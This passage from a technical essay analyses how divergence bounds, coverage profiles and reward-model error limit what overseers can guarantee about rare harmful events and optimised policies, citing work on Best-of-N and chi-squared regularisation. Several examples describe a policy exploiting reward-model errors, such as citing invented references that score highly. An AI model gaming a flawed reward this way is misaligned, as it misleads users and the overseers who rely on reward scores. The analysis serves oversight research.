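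Closed formulas lose much of this advantage. Gerchinovitz and colleagues list several for when the rare probability is in the second position. A refined version of Pinsker's inequality, p + √(KL/ln(1/p)) in the notation used here, gives 0.038. A Fano-type bound, (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/p), gives 0.052. Both are more than ten times the exact limit, which a computer can find almost instantly. Gerchinovitz and colleagues' formula for Hellinger distance gives 0.10, while the exact limit is 0.010.

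Developers often choose reverse KL because it penalises the model for doing things the target would not do. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) uses it to train a model under attack to match a copy of itself that receives the original harmful request. But an estimate of reverse KL can miss the event that matters. If the student deletes files with probability 0.0029, there is a 75% chance that none of 100 sampled tasks include a deletion. If none do, the estimate in the example that reaches the limit would be slightly below zero, although the true value is 0.02.

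Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove a bound on reverse KL for a system that learns to imitate a demonstrator while acting in the world. They note that with the demonstrator on the right, the demonstrator may cause some events that the imitator would not, but the imitator would not cause events that the demonstrator would not. They also prove that an event that is sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator. However, this second bound shrinks only with the cube of the logarithm of the event's rarity, and it has a very large constant. With two possible actions, a prior weight of 0.1 on the true demonstrator and a caution parameter α of 0.001, the constant is about 500 billion, so the bound exceeds 1 for any event that is rare enough to be a concern but still likely enough to happen in practice.

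The imitator did much better in the paper's toy experiment, where it recommended restaurants to clients who would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked the demonstrator for help about 487 times per run, and no client left.

#### Chi-squared and the square root

When the target is the base, the event adds about q²/p to the chi-squared divergence. A probability 200 times the target's adds 200² × 0.000001 = 0.04, which uses up the whole allowance. In general, Gerchinovitz and colleagues' bound for chi-squared is

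q ≤ p + √(p × chi-squared).

The chi-squared limit is about 100 times lower than the exact limit under forward KL, because p appears under the square root. This holds even though the forward KL limit is very nearly linear in the divergence. The advantage disappears if the chi-squared divergence is averaged under the model instead of the target. The ratio of target to model is then close to zero on the event, so each unit of probability the model puts there adds only about 1 to the divergence, and the model can give the event a probability of 0.038. For rare events, the choice of divergence and its direction therefore matter more than whether the bound contains a square root.

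These divergences give a useful guarantee for rare events only when they are extremely small. To ensure that the student deletes files at most twice as often as the teacher, the overseer would need a forward KL below 0.00000031, a reverse KL below 0.00000039 or a chi-squared divergence below 0.000001. The divergence must be no larger than roughly the probability of the event. An overseer using only Pinsker's inequality would need a KL below two trillionths.

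The same difference appears in testing. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that if an event has probability p, the chance of seeing it in k of n independent tests is at most e^(−n × kl(k/n, p)). If the event never occurs in three million tests, an overseer can say with 95% confidence that its probability is below one in a million. Hoeffding's inequality, which like Pinsker's does not take into account that the event is rare, would require 1.5 trillion tests to reach the same conclusion.

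#### Ratio caps

If the model never gives an output more than 1.2 times the target's probability, the same cap applies to any event, because an event's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its outputs. Of the limits in the table, only this cap bounds the proportional increase in an event's probability no matter how rare the event is. For an event with a target probability of one in a trillion, the cap allows an increase of at most 20%, while a chi-squared divergence of 0.04 allows a 200,000-fold increase.

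A cap is also much harder to establish than an average. A developer can compute the ratio for any output if both models' probabilities are available, but neither model may have produced the outputs that break the cap during testing, so the evidence has to come from how the system works. Best-of-N, for example, has a cap of N because it can return an output only if at least one of the N draws produced it. If the base policy deletes files in one task per million, Best-of-16 does so in at most 16 per million, regardless of which reward model is used.

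Cohen and colleagues' imitator has a similar cap. It takes an action on its own only with the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to that action. The rest of the time it asks the demonstrator. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, each step at most doubles the probability of any action, so an event within ten steps is at most 1,024 times as likely as under the demonstrator. The probability that the true demonstrator is not among them is up to α divided by its prior weight. With the settings above this is 1%, far more than one in a million. Lowering α reduces the risk but makes the imitator ask for help more often.

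### Good answers that become too rare

A model can also differ from its target by making good outputs too rare. *The Hellinger Bounds on the Kullback-Leibler Divergence and the Bernstein Norm* (2026) proves that forward KL stays within a constant multiple of the squared Hellinger distance exactly when the part of forward KL from outputs more than four times as likely under the target as under the model does. A forward KL far above the squared Hellinger distance is therefore a sign that the model gives some of the target's outputs far too little probability. In the extreme case where the target gives an answer a probability of 0.01 and the model gives it zero, the squared Hellinger distance can be as low as 0.01, but the forward KL is infinite.

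Missing outputs matter most when a developer samples a model many times. Chen and colleagues define the *coverage profile* for this case. For a given N, it is the probability that a response drawn from the target is at least N times as likely under the target as under the model. Despite the name, lower values are better. Suppose one correct proof has probability 0.1 under the target and 0.001 under the model, and every other response is more likely under the model than under the target. The proof's ratio is 100, so the coverage profile is 0.1 for N from 1 to 100 and zero for larger N.

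N corresponds roughly to a sampling budget. Chen and colleagues consider Best-of-N with the true reward, as when a program checks each proof. If the coverage profile at M is at most one half, drawing 2M ln(1/ε) responses is enough to bring the expected reward within that coverage profile plus ε of the target's. For M = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is 921 responses. Conversely, they prove that for any model and any N, there is some task on which Best-of-N falls short of the target by at least half the coverage profile at 2N.

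#### Why KL gives only a logarithmic bound

Let u be the target's probability for a response divided by the model's. The expression ln u − 1 + 1/u is never negative, and it grows with u once u is above 1. Its average under the target is at most the forward KL, because ln u averages to the KL and 1/u averages to at most 1. Every response with u ≥ N adds at least ln N − 1 + 1/N to the average in proportion to its probability. Therefore

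coverage profile at N ≤ KL/(ln N − 1 + 1/N).

In the example with the proof, the forward KL is at least 0.367 nats. At that value, the bound at N = 100 is 0.101, almost exactly the true value of 0.1, so KL alone cannot give a much better bound. Swapping the target and the model gives a limit on outputs that the model makes too likely. This limit gives the table's figure for reverse KL, 0.02/(ln 2,872 − 1) ≈ 0.0029.

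The bound improves very slowly with N. If the KL is 1 nat, the bound is 0.28 at N = 100 and 0.078 at N = 1,000,000, so taking 10,000 times as many samples shrinks it by less than a factor of four. To reach 0.01, N would have to be about 7 × 10⁴³. A limit on the coverage coefficient, the average probability ratio used in later sections, would instead give a bound that falls as 1/N.

The bound becomes useless for long responses, because the KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of its tokens' contributions. Suppose each token adds 0.01 nats. A 1,000-token response then has a KL of 10, and the bound is above 1, so it excludes nothing, until N reaches about 60,000. For a 10,000-token response, the KL is 100 and N must reach about 7 × 10⁴³.

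Growth in the KL divergence with response length can be unavoidable. Chen and colleagues construct a family of language models with one adjustable parameter. For any method that picks a model from this family after seeing n training examples, there is a target in the family for which the KL divergence is at least H/(4n) with probability at least 1/4, where H is the number of tokens in a response.

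### Experiments with a path-finding task

In the graph experiments mentioned earlier, Chen and colleagues trained small transformers, built like the early language model GPT-2, to find paths. In the first experiment, each graph has eight intermediate layers of four nodes, and four valid paths lead from start to finish. The target always chooses one of the four, using a rule about odd and even node numbers. In 90% of the graphs it follows one rule, and in the other 10% the opposite rule. The prompt determines which rule applies, but the calculation is too hard for the model to learn during fine-tuning.

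A simplified example shows how a model's log loss can improve while its coverage gets worse. Suppose the model has learned that one of two paths must be right but cannot tell which. If it gives each path a probability of 0.5, its KL divergence from the target is ln 2 = 0.69 nats. No path is more than twice as likely under the target as under the model, so the coverage profile at N = 5 is zero. The model can lower its KL divergence to 0.33 nats by giving a probability of 0.9 to the more common rule's path, which is right in 90% of graphs. In the other 10%, the right path is ten times as likely under the target as under the model, so the coverage profile rises to 0.1. The chance that eight samples include the right path falls from 99.6% to 95.7%.

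The same trade-off explains why coverage got worse in the experiment while KL kept falling. Coverage was best partway through fine-tuning, when the model had learned both kinds of graph about equally well. After that, Best-of-N success declined too. Across checkpoints, KL predicted success about as well as the coverage profile did when N was small, but less well when N was large. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the lowest KL would have ended up with a worse model for repeated sampling than an earlier checkpoint.

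Like KL divergence, the coverage profile usually can't be measured, so Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between checkpoints. The developer compares each checkpoint with every rival, counting the held-out responses to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability, and picks the checkpoint whose highest count is lowest. This requires only the models' own probabilities, and in the experiment it selected better checkpoints than choosing the one with the lowest KL divergence did.

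Their other experiment varied the number of intermediate layers from 8 to 24. In 5% of the graphs, half of the layers offered a choice of two nodes, and the rule for choosing was too hard to learn. These graphs have 16 valid paths with 8 layers and 4,096 with 24. If a model spreads its probability evenly over the valid paths, these graphs' contribution to the KL triples, from 0.14 to 0.42 nats. For any N up to 16, however, their contribution to the coverage profile is 0.05 in both cases, because the profile counts all responses past the threshold equally, however far past it they are. This is why KL grew with length in the experiment and coverage did not. The task was built to produce this effect, so the experiment doesn't show how often it occurs in ordinary training.

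### Why coverage can improve faster than log loss

Suppose a target produces some response with probability 0.001, and a developer estimates this probability from 1,000 examples. There is a 37% chance that the response never appears. The best fit to the data then gives it a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite. The coverage profile is only 0.001, because it includes the response's true probability without weighting it by the size of the error.

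Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for language models trained to the lowest possible log loss on their data. Suppose a candidate model gives 5% of the target's responses at most 1/N of the probability that the target gives them. In a large dataset, about 5% of the examples will be such responses, and on each one the candidate's loss will exceed the target's by at least ln N. The candidate can offset this only by giving other examples more probability than the target does, which seldom lowers its loss much on randomly drawn data. Since the target is also among the models that training could choose, such a candidate is unlikely to have the lowest loss.

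The resulting bound has two parts, and neither depends explicitly on the length of the response. The first part shrinks as 1/ln N and depends on how many models the class contains when even small differences in log probability count. The second part covers responses that the data missed. For this part, two models count as different only if their log probabilities differ by an amount proportional to ln N. In simple model classes, it barely shrinks as N grows. Chen and colleagues show that neither part can be removed in general. For models of the kind they study with d adjustable parameters, the coverage profile is at most about d/n, apart from logarithmic factors, even where the KL must grow in proportion to H.

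The theorem assumes that the problem is realizable and that training finds the best fit exactly. If either assumption fails, coverage can be poor. Chen and colleagues give an example with a misspecified class of two models. The first is slightly wrong on common prompts and perfect on rare ones, while the second is perfect on common prompts but assigns extremely low probability to a likely response to the rare ones. Minimising log loss can select the second model however much data there is, because its advantage on common prompts outweighs its failure on rare ones.

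They also show that plain stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model after each example, can leave a larger share of responses uncovered as responses get longer. Normalising the gradient, which limits the size of each update, removes this dependence on length in the models they analyse.

### Training for coverage

*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) changes the training itself to favour coverage. During fine-tuning, it skips the examples whose loss has fallen the most since the start, so that training concentrates on responses to which the model still gives too little probability. On a path-finding task, standard fine-tuning had the best log loss and the best accuracy with one sample. Three versions of *TailSFT* had worse log loss but were substantially more likely to find the right path within eight samples.

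They then applied the method to OLMo-3 7B, an open language model. On MBPP+, a set of programming problems, the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 tries rose from 74.7% to 78.8%, while accuracy on a single try fell from 53.0% to 51.4%. On competition problems from AIME, success within 16 tries rose from 15.2% to 18.3%. The largest gain on a coding test was 16.8 percentage points, but OMEGA, another mathematics test, showed no gain. Starting reinforcement learning from the filtered models raised final single-try accuracy by up to 3.9 points. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across checkpoints, because the developers deliberately accepted a worse log loss and got a better model after the next stage of training.

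Post-training can reduce coverage. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions on three benchmarks. The post-trained models solved more tasks with few samples, but the largest base models overtook them with many samples, because post-training had pushed success rates on individual tasks towards either zero or one. Post-training taught the smallest models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, basic skills such as writing well-formed tool calls, and their base versions never caught up within the sampling budget. At both sizes, the post-trained models more often succeeded on all of several tries at a task. An overseer who tests a large post-trained model with a few samples per task may therefore miss abilities that someone with the base model and a larger budget could find.

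## From preference data to errors in the reward

A ranking error depends only on which of two responses gets the higher score. When a developer optimises a policy against a reward model, the size of the score difference also matters, because it determines how strongly the policy shifts towards the higher-scoring response. An overseer therefore needs to know how far the learned reward differences can be from the true ones when the model predicts people's preferences well.

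### The Bradley–Terry model

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the standard reward model comes from the Bradley–Terry model of how people choose between two responses. Each response has a hidden strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. If the strength is e raised to the power of the reward, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is

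P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the reward of A minus the reward of B. This is the logistic function. It gives 50% at d = 0, 73% at d = 1 and 95% at d = 3.

During training, the developer replaces d with the difference between the model's two scores and minimises the log loss on the recorded preferences. If A scores 1 higher than B, the loss is 0.31 nats when the person prefers A and 1.31 nats when the person prefers B.

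Preference data determine only differences in reward, so adding 100 to the reward of every response changes no preference probability. Gao, Shen and Zhang (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model*, remove this ambiguity by requiring the scores to sum to zero. For language models, one such constraint isn't enough, because people compare only responses to the same prompt. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, point out that if no comparison links two groups of items, no amount of data can rank an item in one group against an item in the other. A response that scores 5 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another, and an overseer cannot safely reject every response below some fixed score. The error to bound is the average of (d − d̂)² over pairs of responses to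 the same prompt, where d is the true difference in reward and d̂ is the difference between the model's scores.

### From log loss to squared reward error

Let p be the true probability that people prefer A, and q the model's estimate. As with the harm classifier, the average of (p − q)² is at most half the excess log loss, which is a linear bound.

The next step goes from probabilities back to rewards. The slope of the logistic function at d is p(1 − p), so a small error in the probability corresponds to a reward error of about |p − q| divided by that slope. One over the slope is 2 + e^d + e^(−d), which grows exponentially with the difference. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, identify this division as the source of the exponential constants in earlier guarantees for learning from preferences. If neither the true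 nor the estimated difference ever exceeds R in size, the two steps together give

average (d − d̂)² ≤ ½ × (2 + e^R + e^(−R))² × excess log loss.

One of the two factors is unnecessary. The first step is loose when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and these are the cases in which the slope is small. A direct argument avoids this. As a function of d̂, the log loss has the second derivative q(1 − q), so its excess is at least half the smallest slope times (d − d̂)². Therefore

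average (d − d̂)² ≤ 2 × (2 + e^R + e^(−R)) × excess log loss.

Bong and Rinaldo prove a related inequality that holds without a limit on R. It uses the slope at the true rewards and replaces the squared error with a quantity that grows quadratically for small errors but only linearly for large ones.

The last two columns show the resulting limits on the typical (root-mean-square) reward error when the excess log loss is 0.001 nats.

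| Largest reward difference | Better response wins | One over the slope | Reward error, two-step bound | Reward error, direct bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 95% | 22 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 3.4 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 490 | 6.6 |

Both bounds are linear in the excess log loss, so converting to squared error introduces no square root. The guarantee weakens because the constant is large. At a range of 10, even with the direct bound, an overseer would need an excess log loss of about 0.0000002 nats to guarantee a typical error of 0.1.

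A small reward error always produces a small error in the preference probability, because the slope of the logistic function is never more than ¼. For example, an error of 0.4 in the difference between two rewards changes the probability by at most 0.1. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) uses this relationship to show that reducing the squared error of the rewards also reduces a bound on how many pairs the model puts in the wrong order.

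#### Errors on clear wins

The constant is large because log loss barely penalises reward errors when one response is clearly better. Suppose response A's reward is 10 higher than response B's and the model estimates the difference at 5. It then predicts that A wins 99.3% of the time instead of 99.995%, and its excess log loss is 0.0064 nats. For two equally good responses, an error of only 0.23 in the estimated difference would produce the same excess loss. Overestimating a clear win is penalised even less, since an estimate of 15 has an excess log loss of only 0.00018 nats.

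With limited data, the estimated difference may be infinite. If the true difference is 5 and people compare A with B 100 times, there is a 51% chance that A wins every time. The loss then keeps falling as the estimated difference grows, so no finite estimate minimizes it. Bong and Rinaldo give the general condition for a finite best fit, which is that for every split of the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten one in the other.

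Ranking errors and large reward errors therefore tend to occur on different pairs. Mohri and Zhong's counterexample relies on two responses that the model can hardly tell apart, while the exponential constant comes from pairs on which everyone agrees.

### Whether the constant is real

A large reward difference is hard to estimate from comparisons of a single pair. If A's reward is 10 higher than B's, B wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. A developer with a few thousand comparisons will probably see no wins for B and be unable to tell whether the difference is 8, 10 or 15. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point to the inverse of the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much data reveal about an unknown quantity. For one comparison, this inverse is exactly one over the slope of the curve that converts the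 reward difference into A's probability of winning.

Gao and colleagues prove that fitting by log loss achieves the smallest possible squared error, including the constant factor, when there are many items and the range of rewards is bounded. The variance of an item's estimated score is one divided by the sum of the logistic function's slopes at each of its comparisons. By the same formula, estimating the difference in reward between two responses to within about 0.1 takes roughly 500 comparisons if the difference is 1 and 2.2 million if it is 10.

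A developer who can choose which responses to compare needs far fewer comparisons. Suppose three other responses lie between A and B, dividing the difference into four steps of 2.5. The developer can compare neighbours and add up the estimated steps. One over the slope is 14 at a difference of 2.5, and about 23,000 comparisons, divided equally among the four steps, give the same precision as 2.2 million direct ones. With steps of a fixed size, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the range instead of exponentially. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives upper and lower bounds on the estimation error that depend on which pairs people compare, and recommends using them to choose the pairs.

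Chen, Chen and colleagues apply the same idea while training a policy. If the developer keeps comparing a new policy's responses with those of the original model, the new policy soon wins almost every time and the labels provide little information. Their algorithm instead works in rounds, using the policy from each round as the opponent in the next. The number of rounds is about equal to the reward range. They prove that the number of comparisons needed grows as the seventh power of the range, which disproves an earlier conjecture that exponential growth might be unavoidable. The proof assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features and that the reward class contains the true reward. Ignoring other constants, the seventh power of the range R still exceeds e^R for every R from 2 to 21.

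Their experiments with Llama-3-8B show the effect of a weak opponent. After two rounds of DPO, a policy trained on comparisons with its own responses and one trained on comparisons with the original model's responses had almost equal win rates against the original model (87.0% and 86.8%), but the first had a clearly higher average reward (−3.35 against −4.09). In the third round, the second policy's reward distribution hardly changed. The full algorithm gained less over ordinary DPO, winning 73.3% of comparisons on held-out prompts, compared with 72.4% for ordinary DPO.

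Other theoretical results are less informative about the constant. In *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (2024), the KL divergence between the labels that two reward functions generate is at least 2n × e^(−4R) and at most 2n × e^(2R) times a distance between the functions, where n is the number of comparisons and R here limits the rewards themselves. At R = 2 the upper bound is about 160,000 times the lower bound, which leaves open how much the labels reveal. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes proofs of an exponential lower bound with a different cause, which is that the base policy almost never produces the best response, so the learner may never see it. Comparing closer opponents would not solve that problem.

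#### Choosing a response without estimating its reward

The exponential constant applies to estimating how much better one response is than another, but finding a good response can be much easier. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyses a method that compares every pair in a set of responses once and picks the response that wins most often. If the rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the expected gap between the chosen response and the best one shrinks to zero as the set grows. The method never estimates a reward, but it requires 4,950 comparisons for 100 responses. Sriraman and Block measure reward models for Best-of-N by how often they order pairs wrongly, because doubling every score doesn't change which response scores highest.

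### Bounded and clipped rewards

Many theorems keep the exponential constant small by assuming that rewards lie in a small known range. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that, with N candidate reward functions, the squared errors of the reward differences over T comparisons sum to at most 2e × ln(NT/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million candidates, 10,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 141, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.12 per comparison. The exponential constant here is 2e, or about 5.4, close to the 5.1 in the table for a range of 1.

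Developers can also limit the range of scores the model may give. A finite best fit then always exists, even if one response wins every comparison, and the slope cannot fall below a known value. Bong and Rinaldo object that the developer has to know the right limit in advance, which is often unrealistic.

If the limit is too low, the model class is misspecified. Suppose the developer caps differences at 3 and the true difference is 10. The reward error on that pair is at least 7 however much data there is. The excess log loss is only 0.048 nats, so the average loss barely rises if such pairs are rare. Clipping the scores after training causes a different problem, because all responses that score above the cap become tied and the reward no longer favors the best of them. Large differences are common in some tasks. Chen, Chen and colleagues give the example of questions with a single correct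 answer, where people prefer the correct response almost every time.

Labelling mistakes can limit the range of fitted reward differences. If raters press the wrong button 2% of the time, even the best response wins at most 98% of comparisons. With enough data on the pair, the fitted difference then cannot exceed ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.9, and one over the slope of the logistic curve is at most 51. The estimate becomes more stable but settles on the wrong value, since a true difference of 10 looks like 3.9.

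### Pointwise and pairwise losses

Sometimes developers have numerical scores, such as ratings from people or the share of attempts that succeed from a given step of a proof. Many convert these scores into preferences and train with the Bradley–Terry loss. If the label records only which score was higher, this discards the size of the difference. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two losses that keep the numbers: a pointwise loss, the squared error on each score, and a pairwise loss, the squared error on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Neither loss involves the logistic function, so the exponential constant does not arise.

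In this setting, the developer has several scored responses for each prompt. The expected score is the sum of a part that the model class can represent and an arbitrary part that depends only on the prompt. The second part may be higher, for example, because the prompt is easier or went to more generous raters. It doesn't affect which response is best, but a pointwise model has to fit it. Pairwise training removes it by subtracting the scores of two responses to the same prompt.

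Lee and colleagues prove error bounds for pointwise and pairwise training with a finite model class. The pointwise bound includes twice the misspecification error, which more data does not reduce, while the pairwise bound has no such term. Both bounds also include a term proportional to the largest possible score. This term shrinks as the number of prompts grows under pointwise training, and as the total number of scores grows under pairwise training. With the constants in their theorem, it is smaller for pairwise training when each prompt has at least six responses. They also construct a case in which the pointwise model's preferred responses are, with high probability, worse than the best ones, while the pairwise model almost certainly finds the best response to every prompt.

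For linear models, neither pointwise nor pairwise loss is always better. Suppose a common kind of response has reward θ and a rare kind, 1% of the samples, has reward 2θ. Pointwise training can learn θ from every response, while pairwise training learns about θ only from pairs with one response of each kind, about 2% of all pairs. If the model class is correct, the pointwise estimate will therefore be more precise.

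A synthetic experiment with 200 prompts and eight responses per prompt measured both effects. The policy that produced the data chose responses from a less favoured group 2% of the time. With no prompt-only part, pointwise training gave lower regret than pairwise training by 0.004, on a scale where the true reward had a mean square of 1. Pairwise training gave lower regret by 0.019 when the prompt-only part had a typical size of 0.5, and by 0.25 when the size was 2. But when the data contained no responses from the less favoured group, pointwise training gave lower regret by 0.57 to 0.84, because the pairs contained no information about how the two groups differed.

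They also trained linear scorers on the internal representations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using 800 prompts and scores from three existing reward models. With at least 64 scored responses per prompt, pairwise training had lower regret for all three reward models. At 512 responses per prompt, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. Most preference datasets have far fewer responses per prompt, and pairwise training had no consistent advantage in that range.

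In a further experiment, which used the logistic loss, Lee and colleagues trained models to guide a search for solutions to competition mathematics problems, either on numerical estimates of success or on preferences derived from those estimates. With a linear model, training on preferences led to 16 correct answers out of 100, compared with 15 for numerical estimates; with a small neural network, the results were 13 and 10. Each method had only one search run, so differences this small could be due to chance. Their proofs cover only squared losses, and they leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the Bradley–Terry loss. The prompt-only part also cancels in that loss, but clear wins provide little information about the size of the difference.

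## From reward error to the policy it selects

Developers usually measure a reward model's error on responses from the base policy. Optimisation then favours the responses that the reward model scores highest. The base policy may rarely produce these responses, and the reward model can be far less accurate on them than on average.

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the base policy's answers cites invented references. The reward model gives these answers a score of 1 when they should get 0, and it scores every other answer correctly. On the base policy's answers, its mean squared error is 0.0001, so its root-mean-square error is 0.01. But if a policy learns to cite invented references every time, the reward model's average error on that policy's answers is 1.

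The previous section bounded the error in the difference between two rewards. That is enough here because adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change which response scores highest. With the best constant, the average squared error on single responses is half the average squared error on differences between two independent responses.

### The change of distribution

Let e be the size of the reward model's error on a response, and let w be the response's probability under a new policy divided by its probability under the base policy. The average of e under the new policy equals the average of w × e under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product never exceeds the product of the two root-mean-squares, so

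average error under the new policy ≤ √(average of w²) × √(average of e²),

with both averages on the right taken under the base policy. The average of w² under the base policy is the same as the average of w under the new policy. This is the coverage coefficient C, which equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. Therefore

average error under the new policy ≤ √(C × squared error).

A policy that cites invented references in every answer has w = 10,000 on each one, so its C is also 10,000. The bound is then √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 1, which equals the actual average error. If a policy cites them in 1% of its answers, C is 1.98 and the bound is 0.014, while the actual average error is 0.01.

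A bound on policy regret follows by using the inequality twice. The comparison policy's true reward is at most √(C × squared error) above its score. If optimisation worked, the new policy scores at least as high as the comparison policy. The new policy's true reward is at most √(C′ × squared error) below its own score, where C′ is its own coverage coefficient. Adding these up gives

policy regret ≤ √(C × squared error) + √(C′ × squared error).

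The overseer can choose a comparison policy with a modest C. But C′ depends on the optimisation, and strong optimisation can make it enormous.

### A limit for every method

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that the square root is unavoidable. Their proof covers any method that can draw responses from the base policy and look up their probabilities and scores. For any C of at least 16 that some policy attains, the method's regret is at least ¼√(C × squared error) in at least one case.

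An example shows why. Suppose the base policy gives 100 kinds of response equally often and the reward model gives them all the same score, but one kind is truly better by 0.1. The squared error is 0.1²/100 = 0.0001. The method cannot observe which kind is better, so for at least one choice of the better kind, it picks that kind at most 1% of the time. A policy that always gives the better kind has C = 100. In that case, the method's regret against this policy is at least 0.099, and √(C × squared error) is 0.1.

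### Best-of-N

Best-of-N has a ratio cap of N, so its coverage coefficient is at most N. Its average error is therefore at most √(N × squared error), a bound that grows with N.

A larger N also makes it more likely that the draws include a good response. To measure this benefit, Huang and colleagues imagine another rule that picks one of the N draws so as to imitate the comparison policy. If the comparison policy never makes a response more than M times as likely as the base policy does, this rule fails with a probability of about e^(−N/M). If some responses exceed that ratio, the rule also loses part of their probability. Because C is the average ratio under the comparison policy, at most a share C/M of that policy's responses can exceed M. Best-of-N picks the highest score among the draws, so it scores at least as well as the imitation rule. Setting M slightly below N gives, for rewards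 between 0 and 1 and ignoring constants and logarithms,

policy regret ≤ C/N + √(N × squared error).

For a root-mean-square error of 0.01 and C near 1, the two terms are:

| N | Selection term, C/N | Error term, √(N × squared error) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.022 |
| 22 | 0.045 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1.0 |

The best N is about 22, where each term is about 0.05, compared with 0.01 for √(C × squared error). In general, the best bound for Best-of-N is the cube root of C × squared error, which scales as the two-thirds power of the root-mean-square error. To lower the bound from 0.05 to 0.01, the developer would have to make the squared error a hundred times smaller.

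Huang and colleagues prove that Best-of-N cannot improve on this rate. For every N, they construct a case with a modest C in which the regret is at least the two-thirds power of the root-mean-square error, up to logarithms. They also show that regret can in fact grow with N. Suppose one in 1,000 draws from the base policy is a bad response. The bad response's true reward is 0.32 lower than that of the other responses, but the reward model scores it just above them. The mean squared error is about 0.0001. With N = 1,000, the draws include the bad response 63% of the time, and Best-of-N then always picks it. The regret is about 0.2, even relative to the base policy.

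The guarantee is better if the ratio of the comparison policy's probability to the base policy's is also capped for every response. The chance of missing a good response then falls exponentially with N, so a moderate N is enough, and the regret is at most about √(cap × squared error). Problems with a single right answer meet this condition. If the base policy solves a problem 5% of the time, a policy that gives only its correct solutions makes each of them 20 times as likely, so both the cap and C are 20. For rewards with many levels, the cap can be exponentially larger than C.

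### Chi-squared regularisation

In Best-of-N, N sets both the amount of sampling and how far the result can move from the base policy. Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, controls the two separately. It approximates the policy that maximises the average score minus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence from the base policy, where the developer chooses β.

This policy multiplies the base probability of each response by a weight, which is (score − λ)/β, or zero if the score is below the threshold λ. The algorithm estimates λ from N draws so that the probabilities sum to one. It then goes through draws one at a time, accepts each with probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

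The regret bound follows from the two uses of Cauchy–Schwarz above. The regularised policy maximises the penalised score, so its score is at most β(C − C′)/2 below the comparison policy's. Its own error is at most √(C′ × squared error), which is never more than βC′/2 + squared error/(2β). The terms with C′ cancel, and

policy regret ≤ √(C × squared error) + βC/2 + squared error/(2β).

If β is √(squared error/C), the total is 2√(C × squared error). In the example, this gives a β of 0.01 and a regret of about 0.01, ignoring the factor of 2 as before. This regret matches, up to a constant, the limit that applies to every method.

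Drawing more responses brings the algorithm closer to the regularised policy without moving that policy further from the base policy, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. The algorithm needs about 1/β draws, or 100 in the example, compared with 22 for Best-of-N. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases any method needs about 1/β draws to reach the better rate. A KL penalty, which makes the weights exponential in the score, can require about e^(1/β) draws. The best β depends on C and the squared error, which developers rarely know, so they have to tune β.

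### Experiments on mathematics problems

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, using up to 8,192 draws per problem. The table shows the relative change in accuracy from a single response by the base policy. OASST is the smallest of their four reward models, with 1.4 billion parameters, and ArmoRM is the largest.

| Base policy | OASST, Best-of-N | OASST, chi-squared | ArmoRM, Best-of-N | ArmoRM, chi-squared |
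|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |

With the OASST reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 responses (Best-of-N) was worse than choosing one at random. On MATH, a harder set of problems, Best-of-N with the same reward model lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by 20.1%, while the chi-squared method raised it by 10.3%.

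With ArmoRM, Best-of-N was at least as good as the chi-squared method on GSM8K, and clearly better for Mistral-7B. Huang and colleagues examined one problem and found that ArmoRM gave its highest score to a correct response. In such a case, a large N is harmless. We can't tell this from the squared error, because it doesn't distinguish mistakes at the top of the ranking from mistakes elsewhere.

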